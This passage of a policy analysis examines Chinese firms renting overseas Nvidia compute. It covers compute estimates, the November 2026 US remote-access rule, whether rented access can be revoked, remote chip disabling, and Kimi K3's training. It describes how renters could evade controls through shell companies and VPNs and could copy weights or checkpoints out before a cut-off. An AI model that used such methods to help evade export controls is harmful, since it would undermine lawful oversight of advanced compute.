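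The cloud providers know how much they rent to customers with Chinese addresses, but they do not publish the figure. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers what share of their computing power serves companies based in China, and none would answer. King knew of no provider that gave the figure to the US government. In August 2026, BIS's enforcement arm was still compiling a list of the countries where Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc cites. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that the agency gave no figure for the computing involved when it announced its rule in November.

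Even the providers' own records might not show how much compute Chinese firms rent. A foreign subsidiary like Spring would appear as a Singaporean customer unless the provider looked into its ownership. Some deals are for chips that have not arrived yet. A company might reserve 10,000 chips and use them half the time, which an analyst could count as 10,000 or 5,000. If a Chinese firm secretly controls a data center in Malaysia, one analyst may count its chips as rented and another as smuggled, or both may miss them.

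### Rented compute against owned compute

ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million H100-equivalents of chips in China: 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling and 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers. Adding the rented chips brings the total to about 2.8 million. Renting would then be the largest single source, slightly ahead of domestic production, and would raise the computing power available to Chinese firms by more than half.

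Epoch AI's figures for owned chips are similar to ChinaTalk's. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million, not counting rentals. The two estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk took much of its data on imports and Huawei's production from Epoch.

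King uses a smaller figure for the compute China owns. If 670,000 rented H100-equivalents increase China's compute by over 60 percent, as King's post suggests, China owns at most about 1.1 million. This is close to what Epoch's figures imply for legal imports and domestic production alone, so King may have left out smuggled chips. King also projects that China will own less than 5 percent as much compute as the United States in 2026. That gap, more than 20 to 1, is roughly twice the one Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate.

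ChinaTalk tried to check its supply-side total by estimating demand. In the second installment of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated that China would need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents to run its chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and surveillance, and to train its models. He then assumed that only 20 percent of the chips China has bought are working at any moment, because the rest are in transit, in reserve or waiting for a job. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million, the same as the supply-side total.

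The match is weaker than it looks because it depends on the 20 percent figure. At 10 percent the result would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. Corvino's 20 percent also describes chips that China has purchased, so the result should be compared with the 1.8 million chips that ChinaTalk estimates China owns, not with the 2.8 million, which includes a million chips owned by others.

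A later estimate is considerably higher. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter limits on renting, put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them rented. The think tank forecasts 8.8 million at the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade site's account of the study.

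| Estimate, in millions of H100-equivalents | Rented | Owned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| King, May 2026 | 0.67 to 9 | At most 1.1 (implied) | Not given |
| ChinaTalk, from supply | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Not counted | About 2 (implied) | Not given |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for the end of 2027 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 8.8 |

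The think tank and ChinaTalk agree on the figure of one million for rented chips, but their figures for chips China owns differ by a factor of two. Some of that difference arises because the estimates are for different dates and Chinese firms kept acquiring chips during 2026. Huawei's production explains little of it. Feith cites the Institute for Progress's own estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100s. The rest must come from imports, smuggling, other Chinese manufacturers or different ways of counting.

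Smuggling could account for a good deal. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm SemiAnalysis's findings, reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more with the same electricity, and if most of the smuggled chips were B200s, the total could approach 2 million H100-equivalents.

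At the top of its estimated 2026 production rate, Huawei would need at least two and a half years to make the million H100-equivalents that Chinese firms rent. Buying that many from Nvidia would also be slow. King cites reports that American licenses limit each Chinese customer to 75,000 H200s, which have the same processing performance as 30,000 B200s. Tencent's deal with the Japanese provider covers half that amount, and no such limit applied to renting until November 2026.

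The forecast of 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents predates the November rule and may already be out of date. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that the rule has delayed or cancelled. At the $80,000 per chip that Tencent agreed to pay, that sum would rent about 157,000 B200s, or nearly 400,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the business, however, may have been for customers outside China or for data centers not yet built.

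## How far rented access can be cut off

The case for renting depends most on *revocation*, or cutting off a customer's access. But a provider may be technically able to lock a customer out without having the contractual right to do so. A government may want the customer locked out but lack the legal authority to order it, or it may have the authority but consider the consequences too harmful.

### What it takes to end a rental

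A provider that controls the machines can easily cut off a customer within minutes by canceling its login keys, stopping its running jobs and closing its network connection. It is harder to know which accounts to close. Noah Tan points out that a customer can spread a large training job over several clusters, hide its ownership behind shell companies, and disguise its location with a virtual private network. Closing one account may also just send the customer to a competitor, so to deprive a firm of computing power, every provider it could use has to cut it off.

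The company that runs the machines may sometimes be working for the customer. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips on Alibaba's behalf at a data center in Johor belonging to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, according to Tan Ai Leng (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Reuters found Singapore business filings showing that an Alibaba subsidiary had provided financing to Speedmatrix, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Speedmatrix could presumably lock Alibaba out, but it would be acting against a source of its own funding.

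#### Contracts

Noah Tan reports five-to-seven-year reservations in Southeast Asia, which commit the customer to pay and the provider to supply the chips. A provider that stops early loses the remaining rent and may owe compensation. Outsiders rarely see the terms, but the lost rent alone can be a strong deterrent. Suppose, for illustration, that Tencent's $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider runs for five years in equal payments. If the provider ended the deal after one year, it would give up $960 million, less whatever it could earn by renting the chips to somebody else. Nscale, which got nearly 75 percent of its 2025 sales from ByteDance, would have had trouble surviving if it had cut ByteDance off.

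Large customers therefore have little reason to fear that a provider will cut them off on its own initiative. But a provider could cut them off under a government order, because commercial contracts commonly excuse a party from doing something that has become illegal.

#### Legal authority

Until November 2026, the US government had few ways to order providers to cut off Chinese customers. It could sanction a particular Chinese company, which would require American providers to stop serving it, but an ordinary rental needed no license that BIS could withdraw. The Remote Access Security Act, which the Senate has not voted on, would give BIS that power and set civil and criminal penalties for American and foreign providers that disobey.

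The November 2026 rule requires a license for large rentals to Chinese companies from data centers abroad. Providers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get one or, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, "face future export restrictions." That threatens the provider's next shipment of chips, which should worry a neocloud that wants to grow, but a provider that already has all the American chips it needs has less to lose.

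#### Political will

Malaysia's first response to American limits on renting was fairly cooperative, although Noah Tan had expected Southeast Asian governments to object. Two days after BIS released the rule, the government said data centers had to comply with it, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The following week, Malaysia was advising operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed, as CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports.

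Malaysia could lose its supply of American chips if it refuses to cooperate, and its Chinese tenants if it cooperates fully. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and investors and lenders are now reassessing the risks, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). Telling operators to avoid seven named companies is a much smaller step than telling them to disconnect Alibaba and ByteDance.

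The US government might also hesitate to cut off Chinese renters, because it has to consider how China might retaliate. China responded to the wider US export controls of 2025 by restricting rare earths, and the two governments then suspended their measures in a one-year truce. Stan reports that China has also threatened countermeasures over the November rule.

### How much a cut-off withholds

Suppose two Chinese firms each run 10,000 identical chips around the clock, and the chips have a working life of four years. One firm bought its chips, while the other rents them from a provider that cuts it off after one year. At 8,760 hours a year, the buyer gets 350.4 million chip-hours and the renter gets 87.6 million, or 25 percent as many.

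An hour on a chip may be worth more in the first year than in the fourth, when competitors have better chips. If a chip-hour's usefulness halves each year and the first year's use is worth 1, the next three years are worth 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A buyer who uses the chips for all four years gets 1.875, while a renter cut off after the first year gets 1, or about 53 percent as much. The cutoff withholds less than half of the chips' value, even though three-quarters of their life remains.

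The same calculation works for other dates and rates. If usefulness is multiplied by *r* each year, the chips last *T* years and the cut-off comes after *t* years, then

renter's share of the value = (1 − rᵗ) / (1 − rᵀ)

When usefulness stays constant, *r* is 1 and the formula does not work, so the share is *t*/*T* instead. For chips that last four years, the renter's share is as follows:

| Cut-off after | Usefulness doubles each year | Stays constant | Falls by a quarter each year | Halves each year |
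|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3% | 13% | 20% | 31% |
| 1 year | 7% | 25% | 37% | 53% |
| 2 years | 20% | 50% | 64% | 80% |
| 3 years | 47% | 75% | 85% | 93% |

These rates are illustrative, and the right one depends on what the US government is worried about. If it wants to keep American developers ahead, early chip-hours are probably worth more, because they could let a Chinese firm release a competitive model sooner. If it worries that somebody will build a model capable of serious harm, later chip-hours could be worth more. Researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing, so a chip that could not train a dangerous model in its first year might help train one in its fourth. In the doubling case, cutting off the renter after a year would withhold 93 percent of the value, twice as much as in the halving case.

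The table also assumes that the renter loses access on the day someone decides to cut it off. Ninety days' notice would give the renter another 21.6 million chip-hours and, in the halving case, raise its share from 53 to 62 percent.

A more important assumption is that both firms have the same number of chips. A firm that expects to lose access can rent 40,000 chips for one year instead of 10,000 for four. It then gets the same 350.4 million chip-hours as the buyer, but all in the first year, when they are most useful. In the halving case, they are worth 2.1 times as much as the buyer's, and cutting off access at the end of the year withholds nothing. The threat of revocation therefore has little effect on a firm that can do its work in short bursts.

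A customer may also be able to replace some of the computing power it has lost. If the renter in the original example could replace half of the lost value with Chinese or smuggled chips, the cut-off would withhold about 23 percent of the value instead of 47 percent.

### The restrictions of November 2026

Nvidia, the companies that sell its chips and the US government all restricted renting to Chinese firms within about three weeks in November 2026. These measures partly tested whether rented access can be revoked, although most applied to chips that providers did not yet have.

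Nvidia seems to have acted first, with a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers that the Financial Times reported on November 3. Stan (2026) writes in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* that Nvidia's sales staff communicated the quota orally and that it applied only to new contracts. The newspaper's account came from five people, and Nvidia would neither confirm nor deny it.

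A neocloud could meet such a quota without losing any Chinese customers. Suppose it has 20,000 chips and rents 15,000 of them to Chinese firms. If the quota covers its whole business, it can bring the Chinese share down to 49 percent by adding about 10,600 chips for other customers. Nvidia would sell more chips, and the Chinese firms would keep renting all 15,000.

Chinese companies were already worried about something stricter. When Reuters reported on November 12 that they were rushing to reserve overseas capacity, they feared that a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive would help the Remote Access Security Act pass the Senate, according to AsiaOne. The restriction came from BIS instead, which released its rule four days after the Reuters report without waiting for Congress.

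The sellers went further than Nvidia had by refusing to supply any neocloud that rents to Chinese companies. CNBC reported the refusal on November 26, citing two people. By then thousands of B300s, a newer relative of the B200, had come up for sale, many originally meant for data centers with Chinese customers. Stan adds that data centers in Asia were looking for American buyers and that the price of renting a B300 had fallen by about 7 percent in a month. The fall fits with Chinese customers leaving the market, though a month's prices can move for other reasons. It is also fairly small, so other customers were probably taking up much of the capacity.

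At the end of the month, The Information reported that Nvidia now wanted neoclouds' customer lists, including each customer's needs, before allocating any chips. Faisal (2026) explains in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that Nvidia can also take chips back if the data center they were meant for falls behind schedule. This gives Nvidia considerable control until a neocloud starts using the chips, but not afterwards.

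#### New supply and running contracts

The suppliers' restrictions suggest that it is fairly easy to stop the rental market from growing. Nvidia needed no new law or public announcement, and apparently not even a written instruction. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected the compute that Chinese firms rent to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If suppliers stopped all of that growth but every existing contract continued, Chinese firms would rent 64 percent less compute than forecast.

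A government can block new supply whether chips are rented or sold, as Washington did with H20 sales in April 2025. Renting is supposed to also let it take away capacity that the customer is already using, but there is much less evidence for that. Nvidia left existing agreements alone, and the sellers were withholding chips they had not delivered. Providers with existing Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to obtain licenses, so in early December nobody could know whether Washington would make them disconnect anyone.

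The closest thing to a real revocation was Bridge Data Centers' removal of Megaspeed. Bridge was Megaspeed's landlord, and a tenant under public suspicion is easier to remove than a large customer with a valid contract.

#### Warning time

Chinese firms had plenty of warning that renting might become harder. The House passed its bill in January 2026, ten months before the BIS rule, and the Financial Times reported on Nvidia's quota 106 days before the February deadline for existing services.

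Advance warning of a ban helps a renter less than it helps a buyer. A firm that expects a ban on sales can stockpile chips and use them for years afterwards, but a renter cannot store computing time. It can sign a longer contract, but a government order may end that too, so it can be sure only of the compute it uses before the ban takes effect.

A customer can still do a lot of computing in the ninety days before a cutoff. If each B200 counts as 2.5 H100s and runs at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, a cluster of 15,000, the number in Tencent's Japanese deal, would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. This exceeds the 10²⁶ operations at which Heim and Egan wanted customer checks to begin. A firm with such a cluster already running could start a very large training run on the day of the announcement and finish it before the deadline.

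The prospect of restrictions may also push some customers toward chips that nobody can switch off. Two of Reuters' sources said that traders in China had begun stockpiling restricted Nvidia chips, but they attributed this to fear of a crackdown on smuggling, so it is weak evidence that renters were switching to smuggled chips. Black-market prices were already high a week before the BIS rule came out, when Downing gave a price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s.

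### Can Washington use the threat more than once?

One argument for leaving rentals open is Noah Tan's point that Washington can cut off access "only once." After that, it can no longer use the threat of a cut-off, and Chinese firms have a strong reason to build or find a substitute. On this view, the United States should wait until a cut-off would do the most good, perhaps during a military crisis or when Chinese developers are close to a dangerous capability.

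Tan also reports the argument that passing the Remote Access Security Act could help Washington win concessions through the threat of restrictions, even if BIS never issued any under it.

One reply is that the power to cut off access withholds no computing power until the United States uses it, and Chinese firms keep using the chips in the meantime. In the halving example, delaying the cut-off from the end of the first year to the end of the second raises the renter's share of the value from 53 to 80 percent. The threat may also weaken over time, because Chinese companies will mind losing rented chips less as China's own chips improve. Tan notes that Beijing increasingly requires Chinese technology companies to use domestic chips, that it reacted coolly to the offer of H200s, and that it is reportedly considering import restrictions of its own.

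A rough calculation helps to show when waiting makes sense. Suppose that the amount of compute Chinese firms rent would grow 2.8-fold in a year, about as fast as the Institute for Progress forecast before the rule. A cut-off a year from now would then hit 2.8 times as much compute as one today. But Washington might fail to act when the time came, and by then Chinese firms might be able to replace some of what they lost. Suppose also, generously to the case for acting now, that a cut-off today would certainly happen and that Chinese firms could replace none of the lost compute. Waiting would then withhold more computing power per month only if

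chance that Washington acts × share that Chinese firms cannot replace > 1/2.8, or about 36 percent

If the chance of action is 70 percent and half of the compute is irreplaceable, the product is 35 percent, so the two policies are about equal. These numbers are illustrative. The comparison leaves out the computing Chinese firms would do during the year, which is a reason to act now, and any concessions the threat might win, which are a reason to wait.

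The case for holding back is probably weakest on whether Washington would act. A government waiting for the right moment needs some idea of what that moment would look like and a way to detect it. If it waits for proof that a Chinese firm has trained a dangerous model, the firm will already have the model. If it waits for a crisis, such as one over Taiwan, it will have to provoke China further when it may badly want to calm things down.

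Chinese customers do not seem to have taken the threat of being cut off very seriously before the autumn of 2026, since many had reserved capacity for five to seven years. They may have had favorable exit terms, but it seems more likely that they expected to keep their access. A threat that customers ignore is unlikely to win many concessions. Cutting off some access might make the threat of further cuts more believable.

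Washington can cut off rented access in parts. It could cut off one company, withdraw only the newest chips or limit how much each customer rents, and keep further restrictions in reserve. It can also restore access, as it did when it let Nvidia resume H20 sales four months after stopping them, but it can't restore customers' confidence as easily. A Chinese company that has lost its chips once will presumably keep some Huawei machines ready, so a second cut-off would do less damage. Washington could therefore cut off access more than once, but the first large cut-off would probably be the most effective.

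The November rule uses part of this power. BIS will consider license applications case by case, so it can still offer access to some companies and refuse it to others. Someone who agreed with Tan's argument for restraint in May 2026 would now have to decide how many licenses BIS should grant and what it should ask for in return.

### Could sold chips be switched off too?

If the United States could disable a chip after selling it, renting would lose much of its advantage. Proposals for controlling sold chips involve either checking a chip's location or disabling it, and location checks are much closer to practical use.

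A location check can work by timing a signal. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, called for location checks on exported chips but did not require a way to disable the chips. Nvidia already has location software for some of its newest chips.

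Such checks would help catch smugglers, but they would not make a lawful sale revocable. In October 2026 a Chinese university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s even though it was on a US export blacklist, according to procurement records that Reuters cites. Washington now allows some H200 sales to China, so confirming that the chips were in China would not have revealed that the wrong customer had them. Even if American officials had found out, they could not have turned the chips off.

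Remote disabling would need something more, such as a chip that stops working unless its maker sends it a new digital permit every few months. A buyer would then depend on the supplier almost as much as a renter does. But unlike a renter, it would have the chip in its own building and years to look for a way around the lock. Foreign customers would have to accept that Washington could shut down their data centers, and that a hacker who stole the signing keys might be able to do the same. Many would probably prefer a Huawei chip without the lock. A new requirement also wouldn't affect the chips already in China.

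## What the renter keeps after access ends

When a provider disconnects a customer, it regains the use of its machines, but a customer that was training a model will usually have saved a copy elsewhere by then, and nobody can revoke that copy. This is the strongest objection to renting. Its strength depends on how large a model the customer can train before losing access, and on whether the customer could have trained the same model without renting.

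### How a model leaves the data center

Training on rented chips produces a file of weights that works just as well on other machines. The file is easy to copy out. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion weights, which take up about 5.56 terabytes at two bytes each, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explanation of the model's training by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send that to Beijing in about 75 minutes.

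The customer can copy the model out before training ends. Some of the chips in a large cluster will fail during training, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a record of the weights and everything else it needs to resume. A checkpoint is several times larger than the weights alone, but the customer could still copy one out every week. If the provider cut off access, the customer would lose at most a week's work, though it would need another large cluster to continue.

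Once the customer has copied the model out of the cloud, they can run it on any chips with enough memory and suitable software. Tan notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions require physical access to chips, which renting doesn't provide. A Chinese developer could get around this limit by training a model in Malaysia and installing a smaller version on hardware in China.

A provider could try to keep the weights inside the data center and let the customer use the model only there. It would have to restrict outgoing data tightly, because a customer can move 5.56 terabytes in thirty days at 17 megabits per second, about the rate of a few video streams. Few developers would agree to leave their main asset with a company that might have to obey the U.S. government. There is no sign that any of the reported deals works this way.

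### What else the customer keeps

Besides the model, a customer can take away *synthetic data*, which is text that one model generates for training another, such as solutions to math problems that a program has checked. A thousand B200s running K3 could generate about 2.8 trillion *tokens* (words or parts of words) in thirty days, or around 11 terabytes of text, which the customer could download. This estimate assumes that each B200 runs at 10 percent of its theoretical speed. K3 uses about 104 billion of its weights for each token, and each weight used takes roughly two operations, so a B200 at that speed would generate about 1,100 tokens a second.

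Experimental results take up much less space and may be worth more. Developers test changes on small models before a large training run, and a finding about which design learns faster applies to every later run, including runs on Huawei chips. K3's design reportedly made training nearly 2.5 times as efficient. If a firm discovered a similar improvement on rented chips and then lost access to them, it could still train nearly 2.5 times as efficiently on its own chips.

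The customer's engineers also keep what they have learned about running thousands of chips together, although some of that is specific to Nvidia's hardware.

The customer loses the next training run, any service running on the rented chips, and anything it had not yet copied.

### How much training a rental buys

The size of a training run is simple to estimate:

operations = chips × peak rate × utilization × seconds

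A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A common assumption is that a well-run training job achieves 40 percent of that rate, a share called utilization. At 40 percent utilization, one B200 would perform about 7 × 10²¹ operations in ninety days (7.776 million seconds), and the 2,300 Blackwells that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used in Indonesia would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵.

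The table applies the same assumptions to other rentals. It treats every Blackwell chip as a B200 and uses ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million H100-equivalents for the whole market.

| Rented chips | Operations in 90 days | Operations in a year | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, 2,300 Blackwells | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 × 10²⁵ | 18 months |
| Tencent in Indonesia, 6,000 GB300s | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 7 months |
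| Tencent's Japanese provider, 15,000 B200s | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 86 days |
| Everything Chinese firms rent | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 3 days |

The last row is only a measure of scale, since the chips are in many places and serve many customers. The other rows could be too low by half, because chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers and some developers now train with those. They could also be too high, because 40 percent is hard to reach on an unfamiliar cluster. (Counting each B200 as 2.5 H100s gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ for Tencent's 15,000 chips rather than 1.05 × 10²⁶.)

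Tan wrote in May 2026 that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to fine-tune frontier models but "orders of magnitude fewer" than it would need to train new ones. At the time, outsiders could only guess how much computing a frontier model took. In December, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American AI developer Anthropic, published figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

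By that measure, INF Tech's cluster would fall short by a factor of about six after ninety days, less than an order of magnitude, and by a factor of 1.5 after a year. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes an Anthropic statement that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ operations, including the later stages of training. If one of these models took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, INF Tech's chips could have performed them in under six months.

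Tan's remark is more plausible for the largest models. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the strongest Claude models could have used more compute than a statement about "most" of them suggests. One estimate in a LessWrong discussion, *My picture of the present in AI*, puts Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Spud at around 10²⁷ operations each. A ninety-day run of that size would need about 62 times as many chips as INF Tech had. But Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, so the gap may well be smaller.

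#### The same operations in less experienced hands

A cluster that can perform 10²⁶ operations will not necessarily produce a model as good as Claude. Kaplan attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and Anthropic keeps many of its own secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A start-up might need several times as much computing to get the same result.

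It would also need computing for experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* lists this among the main inputs to algorithmic progress, and developers also use a lot of it on runs that fail. If a firm used three operations on experiments and failures for every one in the final run, INF Tech's cluster would need a year, rather than ninety days, to produce a model whose final run took 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

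A single run can be a small part of what an AI developer spends on compute. Ninety days on the 15,000 chips in Tencent's $1.2 billion deal cost it about $60 million if the deal lasts five years, or about $100 million if it lasts three. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, You's analysis for Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that presumably went on answering customers' requests, but a firm that can rent enough chips for one run is still far from being able to compete with Anthropic year after year.

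Fine-tuning, though, is a bigger concession than Tan's wording suggests. After a model has learned to predict text, developers improve it with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the model's weights to favor the attempts that succeed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives Kaplan's figures for three versions of Claude Sonnet. They were almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 was worse at predicting text than GPT-4.5, but scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137. The tests used different settings, so small differences mean little. Still, a company with 2,300 rented chips can download a strong model that somebody else has trained and spend all its computing on improving it, rather than start from random weights.

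### Kimi K3

K3 is the most prominent model in the argument over rented chips. Moonshot announced it on July 16, 2026 and published the weights ten days later, when it was the largest model anyone could download, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Between those dates, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the White House's accusation about Moonshot's chips. He named them as Nvidia's GB300s but said only that Moonshot had "likely" used them for training, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

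Kratsios accused Moonshot of breaking the export rules, and nobody has published evidence of how much of K3's training, if any, took place in Thailand. Later coverage was often less careful about these points. Stanciuc, for example, writes that K3 showed Chinese firms could still access Blackwell chips by completely legal means.

Moonshot released a detailed technical report but did not disclose how many chips it used for the main training run, what type they were, or how much text it trained on. 华尔街见闻 guesses that Moonshot had several thousand chips of the H100's generation and probably no large cluster of the newest Blackwell systems. If that guess is right, most of the training can't have been done on Blackwells in Thailand.

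A rough estimate of the computing used to train K3 is still possible. Training takes about six operations for each weight in use and each token of text, or about 6.3 × 10¹¹ operations per token for K3's 104 billion weights in use. Chinese developers have reported training earlier large models on roughly 15 to 36 trillion tokens. With that much text, K3 would have taken between 0.9 and 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which 2,300 B200s could perform in about 50 to 130 days. Even with 100 trillion tokens, they would need just under a year.

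The true figure could easily be several times higher, because this estimate leaves out experiments, reinforcement learning and the extra compute needed for very long documents, and because models that use only some of their weights at a time often run at less than 40 percent utilization. Even so, K3 scored nearly as well as the best American models on benchmarks, and a rental the size of INF Tech's may have been enough for its main training run. That is hard to reconcile with a shortfall of orders of magnitude.

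K3's strength may also come partly from American models. Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) identifies the stronger model as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If the accusation is true, some of K3's ability came through ordinary subscriptions or other access to Claude, which tighter limits on chip rentals would not have blocked. Moonshot also keeps any answers it collected.

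#### Publishing the weights

Until July 26, Moonshot controlled the copies of K3. Beijing could have ordered the company to withdraw the model, or Washington could have offered something in return for its withdrawal, though neither was likely. After strangers had downloaded the weights, nobody could withdraw the model.

Publication also means that ending Moonshot's access to compute no longer keeps K3 from being used. Another company can run the model on its own chips, in China or elsewhere, and can retrain it to answer requests that Moonshot's version refuses. The technical report gives competitors much of the information about how K3 was made.

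A published model like K3 gives China little commercial advantage, because American companies can download it too. But publication clearly increases the risk that someone will use a model to build a weapon or attack a power grid, because it gives access to people whom neither government can identify.

### Rented training and rented inference

A customer that rents chips for inference keeps much less when access ends. Suppose ten million people use K3 every day, and the model processes 20,000 tokens a day for each of them. At two operations per token for each weight in use, and with chips running at 10 percent of their theoretical speed, the service would need about 2,100 B200s, which is close to the size of INF Tech's cluster. If the customer used the chips for ninety days of training, it would keep a model it could use for years. Ninety days of inference would leave it with the revenue from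 that period, and it would need other chips to keep serving its users.

Moonshot's experience suggests that this need is real. Within days of K3's launch, the company suspended new subscriptions because users had strained its computing capacity, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026). It already had the finished weights but not enough chips to run them on.

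Moonshot then seems to have looked for more computing power. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reported that it had approached European providers, mainly about inference but also about clusters for training. Later that month, the company dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia after the US announced its rule on remote access, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, which cites two people. That sum would have rented about 1,900 Blackwells at the price per chip in Tencent's Japanese deal. The rule therefore seems to have kept Moonshot from getting computing power it wanted, though it did nothing about K3.

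Inference customers can replace lost chips more easily than training customers can. A large training run needs thousands of similar chips in constant communication, but a copy of a finished model can run on a small group, and different copies can run on different kinds of chip in different cities. A firm that loses 2,000 rented B200s might replace them with a few hundred Huawei chips in one city and some smuggled chips in another. Cutting off rented inference therefore hurts the firm only while such substitutes are scarce or expensive.

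Nvidia's advanced chips do appear to be expensive to rent in China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that financing documents seen by Bloomberg describe an August deal in which Moonshot rented 32 B300 servers in the western Chinese city of Qingyang for about $65 million. Bloomberg put the price at roughly 350 percent above the American rate. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner, a Beijing company that describes itself as a drone distributor. If the deal is real, it came too late to help train K3. Because both the owner and the servers are in China, it would give Washington none of the control that makes renting attractive.

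Withdrawing inference can limit how many people use a model, but it won't stop a small, determined group. The full weights of K3 fit in the memory of about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which would cost less than $2 million at $25,000 apiece. Compressing each weight to four bits would reduce the number of chips to about 18, not counting the working memory the model needs while it runs. A military laboratory could find that many without renting any.

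One kind of inference, generating synthetic data, also leaves a lasting result. The customer runs a finished model on rented chips, as a chatbot company does, but can download the output and train a model on it later. Whether a cut-off comes too late depends on what the customer was producing, and the distinction between training and inference is only a rough guide to that.

### Compared with selling, and with denial

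Selling the chips would not avoid any of this. A buyer of 15,000 B200s could complete about seventeen 86-day training runs of 10²⁶ operations each in four years, while a renter that lost access after the first run would have one model.

Defenders of renting can also reply that models age. A model that nearly matched the best in July may be ordinary a year later, and a developer that has lost access to its rented chips will struggle to replace it. This is a good reply if the aim is to keep American companies ahead, but a weak one if the concern is a particular dangerous ability. A model that can help somebody design a pathogen will still be able to do so in five years, even if much better models exist by then. Defenses may have improved in the meantime, particularly in computer security, where companies can fix the flaws that an old model can find, but the owner can also improve the old model.

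Refusing to rent compute would probably not prevent China as a whole from doing a training run at the scale of most Claude models. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,500 H100s for ninety days, which is less than 2 percent of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates are in China. The government could presumably assemble the chips if it wanted one such model badly enough.

At ten times that scale, denying access might make a difference. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take 325,000 H100s for ninety days, or 18 percent of the chips in China. The chips in China are of many kinds and are spread among companies already using them. If only a fifth are working at any moment, as ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino assumed, the run would need nearly all of those. An article in Issues in Science and Technology suggested that American cloud infrastructure could be "the missing puzzle piece"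 for a China short of compute, which is plausible for runs of this size but less so for a model like K3.

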